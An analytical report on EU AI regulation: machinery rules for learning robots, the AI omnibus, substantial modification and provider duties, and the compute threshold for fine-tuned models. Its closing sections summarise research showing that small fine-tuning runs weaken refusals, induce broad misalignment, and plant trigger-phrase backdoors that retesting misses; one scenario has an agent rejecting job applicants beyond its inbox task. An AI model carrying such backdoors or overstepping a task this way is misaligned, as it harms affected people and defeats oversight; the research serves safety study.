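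The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear for a person detector that its maker trained once and then froze, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes. On a literal reading, the detector falls outside Part A. If the maker sells it separately, it would probably still belong in Part B of the same list, which covers protective devices that detect people. The maker could then assess it without an outside body only if harmonised standards covered it fully. No such standards on AI in machinery exist yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that works on occupational risks. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report on AI and functional safety in 2024, but a technical report sets no requirements.

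The Commission can add new categories to Part A, and a lack of harmonised standards is one of the grounds for doing so. But it must first find a serious inherent risk. The evidence it has to consider includes at least four years of accident data, and humanoids have barely been in factories that long.

Annex III contains the safety requirements, and its Part B requires makers to assess foreseeable hazards from intended changes in a machine's behaviour. This duty would cover a robot that learns jobs from spoken coaching. Its maker could not list every job that customers might teach it, but could assess the greatest speed, force and reach that any of those jobs could involve.

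Annex III also protects those limits. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The control system must log the versions of safety software installed after sale, and the log must cover five years after each installation. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. After an accident, an authority could use these records to identify the version that was running, which is often impossible with a changed AI model.

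The rule that a self-evolving machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space" fits general-purpose robots badly. The movement space is easy to define, but the task is not. If the task is "whatever the user asks", the rule allows any task, and if it is "stack cartons", the maker loses the benefit of using a general-purpose model. A sensible maker would probably define the task by the kinds of object the robot may handle, the largest load and the places where it may work. The definition of machinery raises a similar problem, because it describes parts joined together "for a specific application", and a humanoid sold to do many jobs has no obvious specific application.

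### What the AI omnibus changed for machinery

Until July 2026, an AI system in a machine could fall under two sets of rules at once. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which include aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the high-risk requirements have to come through the product's own law.

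The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the AI omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. For high-risk AI in machinery, the AI Act now applies only through its classification rule, an article on real-world testing, and its final provisions. In exchange, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for AI in products take effect. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers who follow harmonised standards under the AI Act are presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI.

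The omnibus justifies the move by saying that the two laws might overlap and that machinery is a specific sector that needs simpler rules. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The two laws also define "safety component" and "substantial modification" differently, so the same update to a robot's person detector could have counted as a substantial modification under one law but not the other. The argument about double work is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to include its risk and quality management requirements in their existing systems.

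Trade unions objected to the change, and the European Trade Union Confederation published its position on the omnibus. The legal text gives workers reasons for concern. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26, under which employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. General EU workplace law still requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, but less specifically. The omnibus also describes the new requirements as health and safety requirements, so it is uncertain how far they will protect other rights, for example when a robot's cameras record people at work.

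The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so they will not fill the gap if the delegated acts are late or if Parliament or the Council rejects them. Legislators took a milder approach to the product laws that stayed in Section A, letting the Commission switch off individual AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equal protection. They could have done the same for machinery and kept the AI Act as a fallback. EUROGIP reads the change for machinery as reorganising duties rather than removing them, but adds that its effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

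The dispute affects only some robots, because an AI system in a machine counts as high-risk under this part of the AI Act only if the product needs outside assessment and the AI system is either a safety component or the product itself. A humanoid with a VLA and a conventional safety controller probably fell outside these rules before the omnibus and still does. For the machines that are affected, such as robots that rely on a learned person detector, the list also omits Article 25 of the AI Act, which makes a firm responsible as the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The Commission is not required to carry that article over, so who is responsible for a modified robot will depend on the Machinery Regulation's own test, which does not count a new purpose as a modification.

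## The AI Act's rules for a system put to a new purpose

Under the AI Act, a new purpose alone can count as a substantial modification of a high-risk AI system outside machinery, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores loan applications. Under the Machinery Regulation, a factory that switches a robot cell from cartons to sheet metal has substantially modified it only if the new job requires reworked safety controls or a stronger machine.

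### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after it goes on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also have one of these effects:

- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
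- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The AI omnibus of July 2026 did not change this wording, as the comparison of the old and new texts in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The provider sets the intended purpose by describing it in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

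Under the AI Act's definition, it makes no difference how easily the provider can fix the problem, whereas a factory can stay below the machinery threshold by choosing a gripper that needs no new sensor. The word "affects" is imprecise, because even retraining that makes a hiring tool more accurate for everyone affects, in a sense, how it meets the accuracy requirement. The sensible reading is that the change must put compliance in doubt, but the definition has no equivalent of the machinery rule's condition that a change create a hazard or increase a risk.

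Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, analyzes the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Three of those companies, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the series in which the paper appears. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper, but companies that sell or use general-purpose AI have an interest in a narrow reading of the rule.

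In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that judges applicants from video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. Promotion is a separate entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and nobody tested the tool on the new data.

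Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses it for all its vacancies, from cashiers to accountants. The listed use is still recruitment, but the vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs, so the wording favours calling this a new purpose.
- The HR department retrains the tool every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between groups of applicants.
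- Someone changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. No code or training data changes, but different people get interviews.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly.

In each case, a lot depends on what the vendor wrote in the original assessment. If the vendor assessed the full range of the settings, for example, the new cut-off is a planned change.

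### The new assessment and its exception

After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same user. Schnurr points to the EU's Blue Guide, under which nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, so the assessor may not have to start from scratch.

Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a hiring tool might adjust its rankings to recruiters' feedback within accuracy limits that the vendor has declared and tested. The exception no longer applies if the tool drifts outside those limits.

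Providers can therefore choose how much to assess at the start. Schnurr observes that this choice determines how the work of later reassessment is divided among the firms in the supply chain. The integrator of a robot cell similarly chooses whether to assess one path or the whole space the arm may enter. But an integrator can measure the arm's stopping distance anywhere in that space, whereas a vendor can't test a model that its supplier has not yet built. The vendor could state that it will install newer models, but that would not show whether the tool will still treat applicants fairly. The Act does not make clear whether such a statement would make the replacement "foreseen".

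### How another firm becomes the provider

Article 25(1) sets out three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, which may be a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

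A staffing agency that sells a vendor's ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider without altering the software. The retailer in Schnurr's example becomes the provider by substantially modifying its tool. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. A firm can become the provider without selling the system, because under the Act a firm also puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use.

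If the original provider makes the change, it remains the provider and must do the new assessment itself. The vendor that installs a newer model in the retailer's hiring tool must therefore decide whether this is a substantial modification, and the retailer may never learn that the question arose.

### A general assistant that ranks job applicants

The change of purpose matters most for general-purpose systems. Suppose a company licenses a general chat assistant, which its provider has not sold as a high-risk system, and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a prompt, a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Nobody has changed the model's weights. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the company has given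 the assistant that purpose.

The company then has to manage the tool's risks, document it, arrange human oversight, test its accuracy, carry out its own conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database.

Having a recruiter make the final decision does not remove these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The draft's part on employment adds that a tool counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by drawing up a shortlist that a recruiter may override.

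The Act exempts some minor tasks within the listed uses. The European Commission's web page *Employment* gives examples of exempt systems, including one that organises CVs in a searchable database and one that schedules interviews. A provider that relies on an exemption has to record its reasons and register the system. The exemptions never apply to profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. A tool that ranks applicants by suitability profiles them, so it cannot be exempt.

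Responsibility could also fall on the assistant's original provider, depending on how it advertised the assistant. Under the European Commission draft, a general-purpose system is itself high-risk if its documents and marketing present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this requirement may be hard to meet, because many providers explicitly market their products for HR and recruitment.

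If the assistant's provider advertises it for screening CVs, the provider should have assessed it for recruitment before selling it. The company that builds the ranking tool would then be starting from a high-risk system, so the rule about turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one would not apply. The company might still be a provider because it has developed a new system of its own, or it might only be a deployer. The Commission's draft does not work through this case.

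### Recruiters who use the assistant on their own

In a harder variant, a company gives the assistant to all its employees. Recruiters still screen and rank applicants by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

The European Commission draft helps with the first of the question's two parts, which is whether the work itself is high-risk. Converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories is preparatory. Checking a candidate's profile against the job description is high-risk if it can restrict the person's access to the job. Summarizing a CV could be preparatory or high-risk. The summary may just list the facts, but if it leaves out a qualification, the applicant may lose an interview.

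The second part is whether anybody has changed the assistant's purpose. The provider's documents set the intended purpose, and a recruiter does not alter them by typing a question. If the company has written a prompt for comparing candidates and told its recruiters to use it, the result is close to the purpose-built ranking tool, and the company is probably the provider. If recruiters use the assistant to compare candidates without the company's knowledge, it looks more like misuse, and the company is probably only the deployer of an ordinary system, with none of the high-risk duties. The company's role is much less clear when managers know about the practice and tolerate it.

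Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A university faces the same problem if its teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, and mark the students' work by hand against those answers. The draft guidelines treat marking as a high-risk use, but the assistant does not process any student's work.

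The argument against a high threshold is that the applicant faces the same risk whether the use is informal or the company deliberately decided on it. Informal use may be worse, because each recruiter phrases the question differently, nobody tests the answers for bias, and the company may keep no record. A threshold that depends on a deliberate decision also gives companies a reason not to find out what their staff do. Lawmakers could require employers to set a policy on such uses without requiring a full conformity assessment, but Article 25 has no such intermediate requirement.

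### An agent that enters a high-risk field by itself

The third variant involves an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks using other software. Suppose a manager asks an agent with access to the company's e-mail to clear the backlog in a shared inbox. Some of the messages are job applications, so the agent compares them, forwards the best and sends rejections to the other applicants, even though the company never decided to use AI for hiring.

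Article 25(1) makes a firm responsible if it modifies a system's purpose, but in this case no one did. Schnurr thinks the provision is badly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The European Commission draft treats several linked AI systems, including agents, as one system so that firms cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. This applies only if the systems' combined actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, so it does not cover the inbox.

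Responsibility therefore depends on the agent's original documents. If its provider sold it as able to handle any office task and did not consistently exclude hiring, then under the draft guidelines the agent was probably a high-risk system from the start, and the provider is responsible. If the provider did consistently exclude hiring, there may be no one with a provider's duties for what the agent did. The company still has to answer for the rejections under EU equality law, which covers access to employment. But under that law an applicant who suspects discrimination has to bring a claim afterwards, while the high-risk rules require someone to test for it beforehand.

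The company could prevent much of this by restricting which messages the agent can open and whom it can write to. But the Act's high-risk rules would not require such limits here, because those rules apply only once a system has a high-risk purpose.

### The missing baseline

Schnurr's main objection is that the AI Act's rule on substantial modification requires comparing a system with an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems generally lack. No one has carried out a conformity assessment of a general chat assistant, and it is hard to say when its purpose has changed if that purpose was to answer whatever people ask.

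This objection is strong against using Article 3(23) for general-purpose systems but weaker against Article 25(1). A company can decide whether an assistant has become a high-risk system by comparing the new use with the Act's list, which is the same for everyone, without knowing what the original provider assessed. That makes the purpose-built recruiting tool an easy case, even though the assistant had no baseline.

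A firm that becomes the provider has no earlier assessment to build on, so it must test the whole system itself, including a model whose training it did not control. A change of purpose that falls outside the list of high-risk uses does not trigger these rules, however much risk it adds. For example, turning a general assistant into a chatbot that gives relationship advice changes its purpose a great deal, but that use is not on the list.

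The Commission's draft could partly solve the problem by giving providers a reason to write down a purpose. A provider that wants to keep its assistant out of the high-risk class would have to clearly exclude the listed uses in all its materials. These exclusions would form a crude baseline, and a company that used the assistant for hiring would plainly be departing from it. They would not describe how well the assistant performs, though, so they could help identify a change of purpose but not assess it.

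### Connected systems and small steps

Changes can also matter in combination. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score affects the doses that the second suggests during the operation and how readily the third raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The third system's output feeds the fourth, which helps to allocate beds. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer patient data, following a plan the vendor declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

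By itself this is probably not a substantial modification. But the dosing and alarm systems receive scores that no longer mean what they did when the vendors tested those systems. If a patient who used to count as high-risk now counts as low-risk, the unchanged ward system applies looser alarm limits and may miss a deterioration. The integrator of a robot cell would have assessed the combination, but here each vendor has assessed its own product, and it is unclear who, if anyone, has to assess all four together.

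Small changes to one system can add up in the same way. Suppose a vendor's assessment found that its hiring tool shortlisted women at 95 per cent of the rate for men, and the vendor set 90 per cent as the lowest acceptable figure. If each monthly retraining lowers the figure by 1.5 percentage points, the fourth takes it to 89 per cent. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one would see just a small change each time. The numbers are invented, and the Act sets no such limit, but they show why vendors need to compare each version with the assessed one.

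Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though the benefit would have to be weighed against the extra work. That work should be modest for a vendor that has kept its original tests, since it can rerun them on the current version. The Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Like the Act, the Machinery Regulation has no rule for adding up changes, so the proposal would go further than the law on robots.

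### What the original provider owes the new one

When another firm becomes the provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely with it and to supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access, and other help with meeting the Act's requirements, especially the conformity assessment. The company with the recruiting tool might ask for test results broken down by groups of people, or for continued access to an old version to compare with the new one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify which documents or what kind of access the duty covers, or how it fits with trade secrets.

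The original provider can avoid the duty to help under Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Most providers of general assistants have good reason to do this, because the exclusion may keep the assistant out of the high-risk class and spares them from helping anyone who uses it for hiring anyway. A company that ignores the exclusion takes on all the provider's duties but has no right to that help. The maker of a robot arm cannot opt out this way, because it has to supply assembly instructions with every arm.

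It isn't clear how much the exclusion achieves. Schnurr asks where a provider has to put it and whether it also needs technical measures, such as blocking requests to rank applicants. Article 25(4) separately requires anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no matching waiver, so the provider of an AI assistant that has forbidden high-risk uses might still owe help to a company that built a recruiting tool on the assistant.

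According to Schnurr, a firm that modifies a system also appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider. The original provider might find the new system in the EU database, if the firm registers it. A provider that serves thousands of customers through an online interface may have little idea what they have built. It can't warn a company about a weakness in its assistant's hiring decisions if it doesn't know the company uses the assistant for hiring.

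### Proposals for guidance

Schnurr leaves the Act's wording largely as it is and asks the Commission's AI Office for guidance that both engineers and lawyers can use. The guidance would give criteria for when a change affects compliance, such as new functions that bring new risks, or significant shifts in accuracy, bias or robustness. It would sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (its tools, data or prompts), the safeguards, or the human oversight arrangements. It would also list examples of changes that do and do not affect compliance. Such lists already exist for medical software.

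The paper also recommends rules for general-purpose systems and agents that have no baseline, a clear threshold for changes of purpose within one listed use, and clearer duties to exchange information. Schnurr wants the threshold to exclude routine updates, because providers might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. Machine makers have made a similar argument. It is more persuasive for retraining on fresh data than for replacing the whole model, which can change every ranking at once.

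Providers often test a new version by sending it some users' requests while other users stay on the old one. For a high-risk system, such a trial could count as development work or as the use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows supervised real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a registered plan and the consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

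### Dates and missing guidance

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The omnibus delayed them by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in products with their own safety laws, to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

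The Act also exempts private firms' high-risk systems from its high-risk rules if they were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly after it. The European Commission draft of May 2026 still gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when the rules were originally due to start. The Act's preamble treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Such a change to an old hiring tool therefore makes it subject to the high-risk rules for the first time, which gives its owner a reason not to change it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

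The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but did not publish a draft until 19 May. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the delay was a key reason the omnibus passed quickly. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

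Two further sets of guidelines would deal with most of the difficulties above. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among its plans for 2026. One covers responsibilities along the AI value chain (Article 25) and the other substantial modification. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. Even if both come out before the end of the year, firms will have less than twelve months to apply them to hiring tools and other listed systems.

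## The one-third compute rule for modified models, and how little training can change a model

A company that turns a chat assistant into a hiring tool comes under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, whether or not it alters the underlying model. A separate rule covers changes to the model itself. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model can become the legal provider of a new model, even if its use is not on the high-risk list. The Act's preamble mentions that firms may modify or fine-tune models into new ones, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change has to be. In July 2025 the Commission set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model.

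### How the rule works

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

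Few firms could judge whether a change is significant in this sense, so the Commission added an indicator. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the number of computer operations used in training.

Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, a smaller modification could in principle make a firm a provider if it clearly changed what the model can do. But the European Commission's question-and-answer page gives the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. A firm that relied on that page would conclude that it only has to count operations.

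The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical talks with companies and to take formal steps when talks are not enough.

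The Commission chose to measure computation because firms can estimate it fairly easily and because it usually grows in proportion to both model size and the amount of training data. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model noticeably and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, it also says the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large will change the risk. It chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed number would have been stricter for firms that modify large models.

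A firm counts as a modifier only if it acts independently of the original provider. This is hard to judge when a firm fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, because the firm supplies the examples while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission wants to assess such cases one by one and suggests control over the weights may be an important factor. The provider might therefore count as having made the change.

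### When the original figure is secret

Many developers don't publish how much computation they used to train their models. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure uses a fallback threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.

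Each fallback threshold is a third of the usual minimum for its class of model, so a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute usually faces a lower threshold than one who does. If the original developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold based on that figure is 2 × 10²⁵, and the fallback is one-sixth of that.

The rules on what to count also affect the result. For ordinary models, developers count only operations that directly contribute to changing the weights. For models with systemic risk, they also count the computation used to generate private artificial training data, even for samples they discard. Developers need not count testing or the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, although the smaller model can inherit much of the teacher's ability.

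The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for adding up successive changes by different firms. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a provision in the consultation draft that dealt with part of this problem. Under the draft, a modifier would also have become a provider if its training brought the model's total training compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. They approved of this because it would have stopped firms from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing a model's development between them.

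The final section on modifiers does not contain that provision. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another firm adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities. But the second firm added only 22 per cent of the original compute, which is less than one-third, so the indicator doesn't make it a provider, and it is unclear who should notify the Commission.

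### Further training by the original developer

The threshold does not apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run starts, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The final guidelines state explicitly that only other firms can cross the threshold, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

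If a developer gives its own model 40 per cent more training, the law still regards it as the same model, but a customer that does this independently becomes the provider of a new one. The difference makes some sense, because the developer already has a provider's duties and must keep its documentation up to date. However, the threshold does not protect companies that build on the model from a large change by its developer. They depend on the updated documentation, which need not include test results.

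### What a new provider has to do

When a modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model crosses the threshold, its duties are limited to the modification. It must document the changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the modifier releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions, it is exempt from most of the documentation and from appointing a representative.

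None of these duties requires the modifier to test whether the model has become more dangerous. The technical documentation must describe testing and its results, but the Act requires safety evaluations only for models with systemic risk. A lower threshold would therefore produce more paperwork about ordinary fine-tuned models, but not necessarily more safety tests.

If a modifier crosses the threshold for a model with systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

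A firm that modifies a model only for its own use may be exempt from the duties. Schnurr explains in the CERRE paper that the Act's preamble exempts a firm's own model if the firm uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The model must also not have systemic risk. Schnurr points out that a back-office model can gradually become essential to a service for customers, even if the firm never supplies the model to anyone.

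### Ten million tokens against fifteen trillion

The usual estimate of training compute for a language model, which the Commission gives in an annex to the guidelines, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. The factor of six covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

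Pre-training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If a company then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 long novels, the fine-tuning takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

| For the 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |
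| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback threshold if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 690 billion |
| The company's fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The company's fine-tuning uses 500,000 times less compute than the threshold and about 70,000 times less than the fallback. If the company trains on the same text three times, as firms often do, the compute is still about 170,000 times below the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in estimates of training compute, but an ordinary fine-tuner could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still correctly conclude that it is below the threshold.

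For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule compares amounts of text, because the same model is on both sides of the comparison and the number of parameters cancels out. A modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, counting repeats. A hospital that fine-tuned this model on patient letters of 500 tokens each would need ten billion letters to reach the threshold of five trillion tokens. The firms most likely to reach it are AI developers that continue pre-training someone else's model on a huge new collection of text.

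### Small amounts of training, large changes in behaviour

The one-third rule assumes that the more a firm trains a model, the more the model changes. This is reasonable for broad abilities, such as knowledge of a new language. It is much less reasonable for behaviour, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests or gives advice in good faith, because developers shape much of that behaviour in a fairly short stage at the end of training.

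In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how little training it takes to change a model. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave them 330 requests for harmful help in 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only the answers with the worst score. They compared each model's results before and after fine-tuning.

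With 100 openly harmful training examples, the share of harmful requests that got a worst-scoring answer rose from 0.3 to 80 per cent for Llama 2 and from 1.8 to 92 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. That result matters for deliberate misuse, but the effect of harmless data is more worrying for ordinary companies. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers that many developers used at the time to make models more helpful, raised the share from 0.3 to 16 per cent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 32 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most harmful requests still didn't get a worst-scoring answer, but the safeguards had weakened noticeably without anyone intending it.

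The experiment used very little compute. Meta had pre-trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train on about 670 billion to reach a third. Alpaca has roughly 50,000 examples. If they average 100 tokens, one pass through them is about 5 million tokens, some 130,000 times too few. The experiment shows that very little compute can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. It can't show how much a 2026 model's safeguards would weaken, because both models tested are now long out of date and the size of the effect also depended on the training settings.

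### When a narrow task changes everything else

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) describe a stranger change than weaker refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people.

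The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for ordinary help. On a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a fairer measure because they had picked the first eight.

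In one control for this experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of secure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. In another, they kept the flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security lesson, and the effect almost disappeared. The two fine-tuning runs with flawed code used practically the same amount of computation and taught the model to write the same programs, yet only one made it broadly misaligned. A rule that counts only operations would treat both runs the same.

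The effect was much weaker in most of the open models the researchers tried. Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 5 per cent of the time. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, they totalled 3 million tokens, about one two-millionth of the one-third threshold.

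The finding also appears in newer models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. But they deliberately chose training data with a hidden flaw, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own correct documents should expect a much lower rate.

Harmless data can also change a model in ways that nobody would predict from reading the data. Betley, Cocola, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for species of birds. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 personal facts that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography.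 Each fact was harmless and none identified him alone, so a reviewer checking the data line by line would have found nothing to object to. The model still adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

### Whether retesting would catch the change

Testing the model again after fine-tuning is the obvious alternative to relying on the size of the training run, which is a poor guide to its effects. However, the same experiments show that a test can easily miss the change.

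A developer who checks only whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests could miss other misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code, and the resulting model still refused the great majority of harmful requests, whereas a version they trained to comply with such requests accepted well over half of them. The flawed-code model's misalignment appeared in its answers to innocent questions, which a refusal test doesn't include.

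A change can also stay hidden until particular words appear. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write flawed code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the open questions about 50 per cent of the time with the phrase and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. Qi and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2023, when they hid a trigger in a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model gave worst-scoring answers to about 63 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and about 4 per cent of those without it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably pass both models.

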